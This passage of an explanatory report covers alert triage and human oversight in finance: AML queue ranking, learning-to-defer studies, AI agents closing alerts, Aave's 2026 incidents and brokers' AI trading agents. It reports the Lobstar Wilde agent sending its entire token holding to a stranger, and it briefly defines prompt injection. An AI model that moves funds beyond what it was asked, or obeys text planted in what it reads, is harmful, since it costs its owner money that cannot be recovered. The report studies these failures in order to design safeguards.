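| A | 2% | $5,000,000 | 60 min | $100,000 | $1,667 |
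| B | 50% | $20,000 | 10 min | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| C | 10% | $600,000 | 30 min | $60,000 | $2,000 |

Ranking by expected loss per minute puts C first and A second. Reviewing both takes the full 90 minutes and covers $160,000 of expected loss. Ranking by probability puts B and C first. Reviewing those two takes 40 minutes and covers $70,000, and the remaining 50 minutes are too short to review A. An analyst who ranks by probability will find real problems more often, but they will usually be small.

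The method can fail when there are few alerts and time is short. If the analyst had only 60 minutes, the score would still put C first. A would no longer fit, so the analyst would add B and cover $70,000, whereas reviewing A alone would have covered $100,000. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. In a queue of thousands of alerts, each taking a small part of the available time, the loss from following the score is usually small.

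Estimating the probabilities is a more serious difficulty. If the chance that A is real were 1% instead of 2%, its score would fall to $833 a minute, below B's. The two alerts would tie at 1.2%. Few banks could reliably distinguish 1% from 2% for a rare type of laundering, so the probabilities given to large but unlikely alerts need regular checks against what investigators eventually find.

The avoidable loss is also hard to define for laundering, since the bank itself may lose nothing. One option is the amount of criminal money the account is likely to move if nobody intervenes, which can be far larger than the amount in the alert. Fowler Oldfield deposited £149,000 of cash in November 2013 and about £200 million more by June 2016. Ranking by the first month's deposits would have put the company well down the queue, but factoring in how quickly deposits were growing would have moved it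 up.

Ranking by expected loss also undervalues some alerts about small payments. TD's staff were worried about terrorist financing through rapid, low-value Zelle transfers, where the harm depends little on the amount. A bank could give such alerts a high fixed value for *L* or reserve some analysts for them. It also has to stop an alert like B from waiting forever while larger ones arrive each day. A maximum age would prevent this, and US banks need one anyway because of the 30-day filing rule. Reviewing a few low-ranked alerts at random would make it harder for criminals to escape review by keeping every payment small.

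### Learning which cases to pass to whom

The score doesn't account for differences between analysts. One may be good at spotting suspicious cash deposits and another at reading trade invoices. A method called learning to defer trains a model to choose which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The model learns from past decisions how likely it and each analyst are to be wrong about a case.

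Early methods assumed that a person was always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead assigns cases to a whole team at once, within each person's capacity. Suppose that Asha misjudges 5% of cash cases and 10% of trade cases, while Ben misjudges 10% of cash cases and 40% of trade cases. Each has time for one case. If a cash case comes first and the system gives it to Asha, the better analyst, Ben gets the trade case and the expected number of errors is 0.45. Swapping the two cases reduces it to 0.20, even though Ben is worse at both kinds of case.

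*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for testing these methods, limits how many cases analysts can review in each batch, because a workload that is manageable over a month may still overwhelm the team on a particular day. If a model defers 20% of a batch of 1,000 cases to ten analysts, the average limit is 20 cases per analyst. Limits can vary between analysts, and some analysts can be absent. The dataset also includes simulated analysts who tend to agree with the model. They are a useful test because a person with automation bias takes up review time without correcting many of the model's errors.

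Said (2026), in *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector*, tested a three-level system for card-terminal fraud. A model handled routine transactions, an analyst took uncertain ones and a supervisor took those from new or blacklisted accounts. The model could decide alone when its confidence was at least

1 − (cost of a human review ÷ cost of missing a fraud)

Said assumed that a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a review, which gives a confidence threshold of 90%. As the analyst's workload approached its limit, the system lowered this threshold for most cases, so fewer went to the analyst. If the supervisor had no time left, the system refused transactions from blacklisted accounts. TD, by contrast, let customers keep transacting while they waited for a decision.

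The test used 100,000 simulated mobile-money transactions, a quarter of which Said kept back to measure the results:

| Measure | Model alone | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught | 66.4% | 91.2% |
| Correct decisions | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Correct decisions on rural transactions | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| Cases sent to people | 0% | 7.2% |
| Average wait for rural transactions | None | 15 minutes |

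Poor mobile connections in rural areas cause timeouts and repeated attempts, which the model wrongly treated as signs of fraud. Said's system improved results for rural customers by sending more of these cases to the analyst, but those customers waited longer.

The gains might be much smaller in a bank. The reviewers were simulated, so Said assumed how accurate people would be instead of measuring it. Said also raised the fraud rate to 8.2%. With 1,792 human reviews, the team caught about 509 more frauds than the model alone, or one more fraud for every three or four reviews. If only 0.1% of transactions had been fraudulent and the other rates had stayed the same, the team would have caught about six more, or one for every 290 reviews.

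### AI agents that investigate alerts

A single confidence threshold is risky for an AI agent that can close alerts. The agent might correctly judge that alert A has a 98% chance of being harmless. With a 90% threshold, it would close A, although A has the largest expected loss in the queue. The threshold should depend on the loss at stake. If a review of A costs $60 and could prevent a $5 million loss, Said's formula gives a threshold of 99.999%. The agent's 98% confidence falls below that, so it should pass A to a person even though A is probably harmless.

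*CyberAId* proposes something similar for cases where a criminal impersonates a client. The agents' confidence, the value involved and the firm's legal duties would determine whether a person receives the case, and a log that nobody can edit would record every decision. For money laundering, its agents would map payments between e-wallets, bank accounts and cards to look for structuring and shell accounts. They would also replay suspicious payments in a simulated environment for analysts to examine, and write suspicious activity reports. This is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well such agents would work.

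Agents could plausibly help most with gathering evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* includes the customer's industry, owners, notes from when the account opened and previous alerts among the information a model should consider. An investigator at NatWest would have learned from these records that the bank had expected no cash from Fowler Oldfield and that colleagues had already closed several alerts about it. An agent with access to the records could put both facts at the top of the next alert.

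The paper's title also refers to counterfactual checks, which test whether a recommendation changes when the facts change. An engineer could take Fowler Oldfield's file, replace £1.8 million of daily cash with £1,800, and run the agent on both versions. If the agent closed both alerts for the same reason, the amount of cash would be having too little effect on its decisions.

Better access to records alone would not have solved NatWest's problem, because the relationship manager's explanations on file were wrong. An agent that only summarised them might have made the account look safer to the next investigator. An agent would need to compare each explanation with the transactions and cite the payments that support or contradict it.

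Little public evidence exists on how often deployed agents wrongly close real alerts. The rate would differ between banks because it depends on their customers, records and scenarios. A bank that lets an agent close alerts therefore has to measure the rate itself, which is difficult if nobody reviews the closed alerts.

### Checking closed alerts

Some monitoring systems learn from analysts' decisions. Cockerill noted that when NatWest's investigators closed an alert, the algorithm learned from the outcome and became less likely to raise future alerts. Each time investigators wrongly closed an alert about Fowler Oldfield, they could therefore have made the next one less likely.

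The same process can affect a whole category of alerts. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 alerts of one type are real, and analysts recognise 60% of those. The system records 30 real alerts and estimates the rate at 3% instead of 5%. The bank then reviews only half of these alerts and lets an agent close the rest. If the system counts the unreviewed alerts as harmless, it records 15 real ones in the next 1,000 and lowers its estimate to 1.5%. The bank may respond by reviewing even fewer, although the true rate has not changed.

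To break this cycle, the bank should record unreviewed alerts as unknown and have people re-examine a random sample of closed ones. If they find no mistakes in a sample of *n* alerts, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below about 1% takes a sample of 300 with no mistakes, or 150 hours of review at 30 minutes per alert. Showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000 alerts and 1,500 hours, so a bank with few staff can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones.

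The bank can find costly mistakes sooner by checking large alerts more often. For example, it might re-examine 10% of closed alerts above $100,000 and 1% of the others. To estimate the total number of mistakes, it would count each mistake found among the large alerts as ten and each one found among the others as 100. If it checked only the large alerts, it couldn't estimate the number of mistakes among the rest.

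Second reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the first reviewer's, and they need evidence that the first reviewer lacked. At NatWest, another investigator with the same limited records and the same assurances from the relationship manager might have closed the alerts again, and the audit would have found no errors.

Inquiries from the authorities can also help a bank find mistakes, because they bring in information it doesn't have. A bank that receives an inquiry about an account should reopen every alert it has closed on that account. NatWest received a request about Fowler Oldfield from the National Crime Agency in July 2014, almost two years before the police told the bank about their investigation. NatWest did not record the request in Fowler Oldfield's file, review the account or submit a report.

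## Aave in 2026: alerts to users, emergency signers and a voting community

A bank can take weeks over a money-laundering alert, but a thief can borrow more than a hundred million dollars from Aave, a lending protocol, in under an hour. Aave consists of smart contracts, programs on public blockchains that take deposits and make loans according to fixed rules. It held about $25.5 billion in March 2026, according to *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* (yyctrader, 2026).

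Depositors put tokens into shared pools and earn interest. Borrowers take tokens out after posting collateral worth more than the loan. A price feed called an oracle values the collateral. If that value falls too close to the size of the loan, anybody may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. If the collateral no longer covers the loan, the shortfall is bad debt, which depositors or Aave's reserves must bear. Depositors can withdraw only what borrowers have left in the pool.

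Three incidents between 10 March and 18 April 2026 strained this system. The published accounts describe conventional software in all three, not AI agents, but the incidents show what happens when software moves money faster than people can react.

### Who can act, and how fast

Holders of the AAVE token govern the protocol through a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation). They vote on rules and spending, hire specialist firms and delegate limited powers to people and programs.

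| Who | Powers | Who must agree | Normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated risk agents | Change borrowing limits, interest rates and some price settings, within bounds | Nobody, once voters have approved the agent | Seconds |
| Paid risk firms | Monitor, warn and recommend | Nobody | Minutes |
| Risk Stewards | Change similar settings by hand, within bounds | Designated signers | Hours, with waits of up to 72 hours between changes to one setting |
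| Protocol emergency signers | Freeze or pause markets | 4 of 7 | Minutes per signature |
| Governance emergency signers | Cancel a harmful proposal | 5 of 9 | Before the proposal takes effect |
| Token holders | Set rules, grant powers, spend reserves | A vote | Days or weeks |

Despite their name, the risk agents are rule-based automation rather than AI models that plan their own steps. Chaos Labs, the risk firm that supplied them, describes them as making automated updates within limits set by governance. Aave does use AI to review governance proposals. Aave Labs' *Introducing Aave Checkpoint* describes a system, in use since March 2026, in which a person must verify the AI's analysis before a proposal goes ahead.

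The protocol emergency signers hold the power that matters most in the first hour of an emergency. Voters delegated it to them years before it was needed, in votes such as Aave's *Authorize the Guardian to hold the emergency keys for V2* (2021). marczeller (2024), in *[ARFC] Renewal of Aave Guardian* calls the signers a community-elected group. Over one twelve-month period, most signers had a median response time of 2 to 10 minutes. Aave plans to check every quarter that each signer can still sign, and to hold one unannounced drill a year. It no longer publishes new signers' names, which makes these signers harder to threaten or deceive but also harder for depositors to hold to account.

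The signers can impose a freeze or a pause. A freeze stops new deposits and new loans in an asset but still lets people withdraw, repay and liquidate. A pause stops everything, including liquidations. When a pause ends, borrowers who could not add collateral during it may be liquidated immediately.

A separate group can cancel proposals that are malicious or contain serious errors. *[ARFC] Aave Governance Emergency Guardian* points out that this group has more time because a proposal must pass through several stages before taking effect. A proposal usually starts as a forum thread, then goes to a poll on a site called Snapshot and, if it changes the protocol, to a binding vote. For an earlier change of signers, *Community Guardian renewal* scheduled the poll for five days after the thread opened.

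### 10 March: an automated update that nobody checked

The first incident began with a safety mechanism. Many Aave users post wstETH as collateral, a token that represents staked ether. (Ether is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and people stake it, or lock it up, to help run the network in return for rewards.) The value of wstETH rises slowly against stETH, the token it wraps, as rewards build up. An attacker who could make it appear to jump could borrow too much against it, so Aave limits the exchange rate it will accept:

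highest accepted rate = reference rate + permitted growth since the reference date

On 10 March, a newly deployed risk agent tried to update both the reference rate and the reference date. The reference rate had been 1.1572 for more than a year. The agent calculated a new value of 1.2282, the real rate seven days earlier, but the smart contract allowed the reference rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it rose to 1.1919. The date had no such limit and was updated in full.

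Aave's contracts therefore treated 1.1919 as the rate from a week earlier. They added a week's growth and calculated a maximum of about 1.1939, when the true rate was about 1.228. Chaos Labs' own account, *Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that the price of wstETH fell by 2.85% as a result.

The 3% limit was meant to prevent a sudden bad update, but it blocked half of this one and let the other half through. If the contract had rejected the whole update, the old settings would have stayed in place and done no harm. Reaching the target safely would have taken three updates, each with a matching date, over at least six days.

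Rekt's *Aave* reports that Chaos Labs' system submitted the update at 11:46 UTC and that an automated execution layer applied it one block (about 12 seconds) later, without human review. Voters had authorised the agent only about two hours earlier, and this was its first update. The liquidations were over within about two minutes.

A fall of 2.85% was enough to trigger liquidations because Aave lets people borrow nearly the full value of their collateral when the two assets normally move together. Liquidators seized collateral from 34 accounts, in transactions worth about $26 million. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* cites a dashboard total of $26.9 million. The borrowers lost much less than that because the liquidators repaid the borrowers' debts in exchange. The liquidators gained about 499 ether, then worth roughly $1 million. Aave recovered 141.5 ether and planned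 to pay the rest of the compensation, up to 345 ether, from its own reserves.

LlamaRisk, another risk firm that the DAO paid, noticed the liquidations within minutes and warned the other firms. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, posted in the same forum thread, explains that the firm had no power to approve or stop the agent's updates and could not inspect the code that produced them. Chaos Labs cut the borrowing limit for wstETH to a single token and corrected the reference rate by hand.

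The response to this urgent alert was quick by ordinary standards, but it came too late for the 34 borrowers. Even a firm with the power to stop the agent would have had only seconds to act. A check before the update could have helped the borrowers. LlamaRisk argues that either a trial run on a copy of the blockchain or a simple comparison of the new maximum with the current exchange rate would have exposed the mismatch.

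In the *Post-Mortem* thread, Chaos Labs also replied to its critics, accepting responsibility for operating the oracle but describing the fault as a rare case caused by the unusually old reference rate. LlamaRisk's criticism is stronger here, because the 3% limit was public and fixed, and anyone testing the agent's first update could have included it. LlamaRisk also stood to gain from the argument, since it asked in the same post to become one of the people who approve such changes.

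Chaos Labs said it would add a check that rejects any update pushing the maximum below the current rate plus some room for growth. Some users also wanted a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations whenever the price fell suddenly. Chaos Labs warned that this might defeat the purpose of the limit. If an attacker inflates the price of wstETH, the limit has to pull it back down, and that correction could wrongly trigger the circuit breaker.

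Slower problems also went unnoticed. LlamaRisk found that in February 2026 another automated system had kept an interest rate below its published minimum for more than 125 hours. Comparing the rate with the published rule each day would have caught this days earlier.

### 12 March: a $50 million swap and a tick box

Two days later, a user tried to exchange $50.4 million of deposited USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for deposited AAVE tokens. The user traded through a tool on Aave's website that ran on CoW Swap, an outside trading service, and received tokens worth about $36,000.

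The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) compares the two organisations' explanations. Aave blamed the loss on a market too small for the trade. Its website had displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)", meaning the trade would move the price so far that the user would lose almost everything. The user then ticked a box on a mobile device to accept a possible loss of 100%. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* reports that the last pool on the route held only 17.65 WETH, a tradable form of ether, and that the trade pushed 17,957 WETH into it.

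CoW Swap reported several faults of its own. It relies on "solvers", outside firms that compete to find the best route for a trade. The best early quotes would have returned $5 million to $6 million, but CoW Swap's software rejected them because of an outdated technical limit. The only quote to pass was for about 329 AAVE tokens, and it set the minimum price for the order. A solver with a better route then won two auctions in a row, failed to carry out the trade both times and stopped bidding. CoW Swap had no mechanism to detect or escalate these failures.

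The two accounts are compatible. Aave's account explains why a $50 million trade in this market was bound to go badly, and CoW Swap's explains why it went more than a hundred times worse than the best early quote. As yyctrader notes, the better quotes never reached the user. The warning was therefore accurate about the trade on offer but did not indicate that the offer itself was faulty. Cancelling would still have been right, since even the best quote meant losing about 90%.

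Like the Citigroup trader, the user had already decided to trade when the warning appeared, and nobody else had to approve the trade. The user had not contacted either organisation by the time the accounts were published, so their reason for going ahead is unknown.

Aave responded with Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user first turns off the protection in the settings. This is still a soft block, but users can no longer get past it with one tick. It would have stopped both the actual trade and the best of the rejected quotes. However, a single percentage is a weak limit for very large trades, because a 24% loss on $50.4 million is still about $12 million. A lower percentage for large trades would better protect the users who make them.

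### 18 April: 77 minutes to the first freeze

The most serious incident began outside Aave. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, another token that represents staked ether. Kelp locked rsETH on Ethereum and issued copies on other blockchains. A message from another blockchain could release the locked tokens if just one verifier confirmed it. On Saturday 18 April, an attacker got a forged message past that verifier and received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

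The attacker posted 89,567 of these tokens as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in WETH. The timeline draws on the first notice to Aave users, *rsETH incident* (2026); the fuller *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) by Aave's service providers; and *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Glassnode.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the exploit |
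|---|---|---|
| 17:35 | The attacker receives the rsETH | 0 |
| 18:21 | Kelp pauses its contracts | 46 min |
| 18:52 | Aave's emergency signers start freezing rsETH | 1 h 17 min |
| About 19:00 | Almost no WETH is left to withdraw from Aave's main market | 1 h 25 min |
| 02:00, 19 April | Available USDT falls to 1% of its earlier level | 8 h 25 min |
| 02:28, 19 April | The signers freeze WETH | 8 h 53 min |
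| 05:00, 19 April | Available USDC, another dollar token, falls to 1% | 11 h 25 min |

The sources disagree on two of these times. The service providers put the rsETH freeze at "approximately 19:00", which is probably 18:52 rounded. They also put the WETH freeze at about 02:00 on 20 April, about a day later than Glassnode's 02:28 on 19 April. Glassnode is more likely to be right, because it gives the time to the minute and because a user who posted in the forum thread after the WETH freeze was announced still referred to "today's" exploit.

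The attacker had finished borrowing before Aave's signers acted. Glassnode estimates that by 18:21 the attacker had taken about $236 million from Aave and two smaller lending protocols. Kelp's pause prevented the release of at least 40,000 more rsETH. Aave's freeze half an hour later stopped further borrowing against rsETH but did not reduce the $193 million.

Aave has not published a breakdown of the 77 minutes. If the signers responded at their usual speed, collecting signatures took only a small part of that time, and most of it was spent noticing the theft, working out what had happened and deciding what to do. Aave's own price feed missed the theft because it valued rsETH at the official rate for exchanging it into ether, which did not change when the attacker emptied the bridge. There was a clear signal elsewhere. The number of tokens locked in the bridge fell from 116,723 to 223 in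 one block, even though nobody had destroyed a matching number of copies on the other blockchain.

Other depositors then made the shortage much worse by withdrawing their deposits while they still could. Between 18:00 and 19:00, the WETH available to withdraw from Aave's main market fell from $665 million to $1.5 million. The attacker borrowed about $122 million from that market, or 18% of the $689 million available before the exploit. Other users' withdrawals accounted for much of the rest.

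Depositors who were too late to withdraw WETH instead borrowed about $300 million in dollar tokens against their trapped deposits, which drained those pools too. Total available liquidity in the main market fell from $9.77 billion to $5.75 billion in 29 hours.

The WETH freeze came more than seven hours after the pool had emptied. According to the service providers' report, it was meant to stop people from borrowing other assets against WETH and spreading the shortage. It was too late to save the USDT pool, but it may have slowed the loss of USDC. Total liquidity fell by an average of about $139 million an hour in the eight hours before 03:00 and by $45 million an hour in the next twelve. The decline must have slowed partly because the pools were already nearly empty. As Glassnode points out, the freeze also blocked new WETH deposits, the main way the pool could have refilled.

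An earlier WETH freeze would have helped some depositors at the expense of others. It would have stopped trapped WETH depositors from borrowing dollar tokens, leaving more for people who had deposited those tokens, but it would not have blocked WETH withdrawals. When the signers chose to freeze WETH therefore also affected who could leave.

### The argument over automatic freezes

Six months earlier, LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025) had proposed automatic freezes for a different token, USDe, a dollar token issued by a company called Ethena. Aave valued USDe at the price of USDT, so it would have kept accepting USDe at about a dollar even if Ethena's reserves had failed. People could have bought USDe cheaply, deposited it at full value and borrowed up to about $5.5 billion before they reached Aave's deposit limits. The only protection was for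 the emergency signers to freeze the market in time.

The proposed system would have frozen all markets that used the USDe price if any one of three things happened:

- The price of a dollar token backing USDe fell below $0.99.
- Ethena's fund for immediate redemptions stayed below $2 million for 50 blocks, or about ten minutes, or Ethena paused redemptions.
- An independent report showed that USDe was not fully backed.

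The second trigger could easily cause a wrong freeze. According to the proposal, Ethena's redemption fund once ran out and took 98 blocks to refill. The proposed rule would probably have frozen the market after 50 blocks, about ten minutes before the fund was back to normal.

Chaos Labs opposed the plan. It argued that a delay in redemptions doesn't mean a token has lost its backing, since Ethena might use the same cash to protect its positions while an exchange was down. Most of its objections concerned a new method of pricing USDe, which could have caused needless liquidations. It accepted that a freeze could be justified under clear stress and said its own oracles could already trigger one. It also objected that the plan gave part of its own job to another supplier. A commenter complained of a conflict of interest, and LlamaRisk had disclosed that it sat on Ethena's risk committee. The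 forum closed the thread automatically after 30 days without a reply.

Adopting that plan would not have prevented the April loss, because the plan did not cover rsETH. By then the DAO was also losing its main risk supplier, Chaos Labs. Miller (2026), in *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements*, reported the firm's departure on 6 April, twelve days before the exploit.

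After the exploit, some users called for automatic defences. One wrote in the incident thread that the signers, "while incredibly diligent, operate on human timelines". In June, LlamaRisk proposed a broader plan, *[ARFC] Aave Risk Framework* (2026). One program would freeze an asset when it detected a strong danger signal, such as a mismatch between the tokens locked in a bridge and the copies issued elsewhere. A second would lower deposit and borrowing limits as an asset's market weakened. Both programs could only tighten controls, so only people could lift a freeze. The 2025 plan would have lifted it automatically once the signals returned to normal.

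The bridge trigger closely matches what went wrong in April. A freeze within a few minutes of 17:35 could plausibly have prevented most of the attacker's loans, but this is uncertain because the public accounts do not give the time of each loan. LeoDex's *Aave deploys four-layer risk framework after $292M April exploit* describes a proposal, although its headline suggests the plan was already in force. The Defiant's *Aave Proposes Protocol-Wide Risk Framework After KelpDAO Exploit* also calls it a proposal, and reports that Aave's founder said assets that failed the new standard would be removed.

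### What a freeze can cost

Freezing a minor token by mistake usually costs little. New depositors and borrowers have to wait, but existing users can still repay or withdraw. Suppose a mistaken freeze costs Aave and its users $500,000 in lost business, and a timely one prevents a $100 million loss. Freezing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above 0.5%, by the earlier test for acting on an alert (p × L > c). Acting on every alert from a detector with 199 false alarms for every real theft would just break even.

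This reasoning does not apply to WETH, which accounted for 39% of all outstanding loans on Aave. Freezing it by mistake would disrupt a large part of the protocol and might by itself start a run. It would also prevent borrowers from adding WETH as collateral to avoid liquidation. Automatic freezes therefore suit smaller collateral tokens with a clear danger signal, while people should probably still decide whether to freeze the main assets.

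Automation also moves power to whoever sets the triggers. An attacker who knows the triggers might set one off deliberately, and a supplier who chooses them can shut a competitor's token out of the market. Public rules and an independent review of the thresholds would reduce both risks. The same worry applies to human signers. ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, says that requiring more signatures slows coordination, while requiring fewer makes it easier for a small number of compromised signers to do damage. It suggests requiring four out of eight for its own council.

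Time limits on freezes make the choice less stark. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024), the twelve-member Security Council of ZKsync, another blockchain network, can impose a soft freeze of up to 12 hours with as few as one signature, if the council sets the threshold that low. A hard freeze of up to seven days needs nine signatures. A few people can therefore react quickly to a doubtful alert, but they need broad agreement to keep the system frozen for long.

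Limits on speed and size would reduce the need for any freeze. One forum user suggested capping how much people could borrow in each period. If Aave had limited new loans against rsETH to $1 million a minute across all its markets, the attacker could have borrowed at most $77 million before the first freeze, instead of $193 million. The same limit would have made a legitimate borrower wait 20 minutes to borrow $20 million.

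Separate pools also limit the damage, even if nobody notices an alert. Morpho, a rival protocol with separate markets, lost about $1 million in two of its roughly 500 vaults. SparkLend, another lender, had stopped accepting rsETH as collateral in January and lost nothing. These comparisons partly reflect how much rsETH each protocol held, but they suggest that Aave's shared pools let one bad token affect depositors who had never used it.

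### What a vote can do afterwards

Token holders could not have stopped the April theft by voting, because the attacker needed less than an hour and even a preliminary poll may be days away when an incident starts. Several forum users proposed sensible measures on the first day but could not put them into effect.

A vote is better suited to deciding who pays. The service providers modelled two outcomes, depending on how Kelp shared out the loss. If every holder of rsETH took the same 15% cut, Aave would have about $124 million of bad debt. If only holders on blockchains other than Ethereum bore the loss, their tokens would fall by 74% and Aave's bad debt would rise to about $230 million, because the loss would fall on fewer loans and exceed their collateral by much more. Aave's treasury held $181 million, but $54 million of that was in its own token, which had just lost about a fifth of its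 value. The remaining $127 million would barely have covered the bad debt in the first case.

The DAO could decide how much of its treasury to spend and whether to borrow. *Mantle Proposes ETH Credit Facility to Support Aave DAO Recovery* (Miller, 2026) describes one offer to lend the DAO up to 30,000 ether from the treasury of Mantle, one of the blockchains most exposed to the loss. A decision like this deserves days of debate because it involves large sums and people can reasonably disagree about it.

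The hardest question was whether to pause Umbrella, Aave's insurance fund. Its members earn rewards for putting up tokens that the system can destroy to cover bad debt, and they must wait 20 days to withdraw. By 20 April, members with about 80% of the WETH in the fund had already started that waiting period. The service providers recommended an immediate pause, which would have kept the money in the fund until the size of the loss was clear. Critics replied that Aave had promised members automatic rules and a fixed way to withdraw. One asked whether Umbrella was really insurance or "a discretionary reserve" that politics would control.

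Both sides had a point. The fund might have emptied before Aave recognised the loss if there was no pause, but a pause might have led future members to demand higher rewards or stay away. No emergency signer could settle that trade-off on technical grounds, so it was suitable for the community to decide. The community would have done better to decide before the exploit, when nobody yet knew whose money was at stake. LlamaRisk's framework would settle the matter in advance by automatically holding money in the fund once danger signals appeared.

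Voters also have conflicts of interest. In the replies to the incident report, some users on Ethereum wanted the loss to fall on other blockchains, while depositors on one of these, Arbitrum, argued that they had never used rsETH. The largest holders of AAVE tokens may not be the depositors with the most to lose, so a vote can produce a settlement that is legitimate under the protocol's rules but unfair to some of the people affected.

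Sometimes the community can let others act first and approve the decision later. Aave had been using part of its money to buy back AAVE tokens, and stopped on 19 April. TokenLogic (2026), a finance firm that works for the DAO, then published a proposal to make the pause official. Acting before approval is reasonable when a step protects cash and is easy to reverse, but it would be a poor way to handle spending the treasury.

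Votes may be most useful when they set conditions before an automated system starts work. In March, voters approved the price agent with no way to check the code that would calculate its updates. LlamaRisk later proposed that every new agent first undergo a public review of the most extreme change its limits allowed. That would have given voters a concrete question about the March agent: what would happen to borrowers if the reference date moved by a week but the reference rate could rise by only 3%?

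## AI agents at brokers and banks: notifications, approvals and supervisors' demands

Lobstar Wilde, which gave away its tokens a few weeks before the Aave incidents, was an AI agent, whereas the software in those incidents followed fixed rules. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it a cryptocurrency wallet on 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog. Its task was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

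Two days later, a stranger on the social network X asked the agent for a small sum for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly for fun or speculation). The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. The agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

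### Which alert could have helped Lobstar Wilde's owner

An alert about the transfer would have been useless by the time Pash read it. ChainCatcher says the last steps took seconds, and nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer without the recipient's help.

The published explanations of the error differ. Pash ruled out prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and blamed a chain of operational errors. ChainCatcher reports that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, a thousand times as many. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) describes a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance but left the agent in control of the wallet, after which the agent treated its whole holding as a new purchase.

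The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the agent sent everything it had, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the first five digits of its balance to match those of the intended gift. Someone may have worked out the size of the intended gift from the balance.

If the crash was the cause, an alert about the crash would have been the useful one. Monitoring software could have compared the agent's recorded balance with the wallet's actual balance after the restart and suspended transfers when they did not match. Pash could then have responded to the alert hours later without losing anything.

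A limit on transfers would have limited the loss under either explanation. If the wallet had capped each transfer at 1% of its holding, the agent could have sent at most about 524,000 tokens at a time, worth about $4,400. That would have been more than enough for the intended gift. The wallet would also have needed a daily limit, because an agent that repeats a mistake can empty an account in small steps.

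### What customers approve

Brokers now let ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, Inskip (2026) compared seven US brokers by opening funded accounts and connecting them to the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT where possible. All seven had launched their connections that year. Fortune (2026) reports that the Munich-based bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI assistants in August and told Reuters it was the first European bank to do so.

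The connections in Inskip's comparison let an agent trade but not withdraw money. A bad trade usually leaves the customer with shares that still have some value, so a mistake should cost less than Lobstar Wilde's did. The brokers differ mainly in what a customer has to approve.

**Robinhood** requires a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in it. The agent can still read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*. Robinhood advertises approval of each trade as "turned on by default" on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*. Inskip found that this was true for Robinhood's built-in agents. For outside agents such as Claude, approvals were off by default and some customers did not have the setting yet, so a customer who connected Claude after reading the product page could easily assume, wrongly, that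 each trade would need approval.

**Public** offers Agentic Brokerage, in which a customer describes a plan in ordinary language and confirms it once. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* lets later trades go ahead without advance notice or further confirmation. The service can also transfer money, so it may be riskier than the connections that only allow trading. Inskip found no spending cap that customers could set.

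SoFi's **Composer** works similarly, although SoFi does not call it an agent. AI helps the customer write rules, and conventional software then carries them out. SoFi (2026) contrasts this with tools in which AI makes trading decisions continuously. According to Public's help page, its agents also do only what the customer's plan specifies. Human oversight of either product therefore matters most when the customer checks the rules, because the software will repeat any mistake in them.

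**Webull** has two very different connections. Webull says that customers using the hosted version, which runs on its servers, must confirm every order in its own app or desktop program. This requirement is recent. Webull's *Change Logs* (2026) list the new order instructions on 16 September, while Inskip dates the change to 29 September.

The local version runs on the customer's computer and lets the agent place orders directly. By default, Webull limits each order to $10,000 and 1,000 units, but an agent could still place ten orders of $10,000. The software logs every order but saves the log to a file only if the customer sets one up.

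**Interactive Brokers** normally lets an agent only draft trades, and promises in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that drafts never become orders automatically. In October it added an exception, Autonomous Trading, which runs in a separate part of the account (*AI That Understands Your Portfolio*).

| Product | Human approval | Main limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Optional, off by default | Money in the agent's account |
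| Robinhood, built-in agent | Each trade, unless switched off | Money in the agent's account |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | The plan, once | No cap that customers can set |
| SoFi, Composer | The rules, before activation | Whatever the rules specify |
| Webull, hosted | Every order | The customer's refusal |
| Webull, local | None required | $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, by default |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Every order | The customer's refusal |
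| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | None, after a trial period | Cash in a separate partition |

A separate account is probably the most dependable of these limits for a customer who is often away from their phone. If it holds $2,000 and the agent can buy only shares with that money, the customer can't lose more than $2,000, however late they notice a problem. If the agent can borrow or use some options strategies, losses can exceed the deposit.

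### Notifications after each trade

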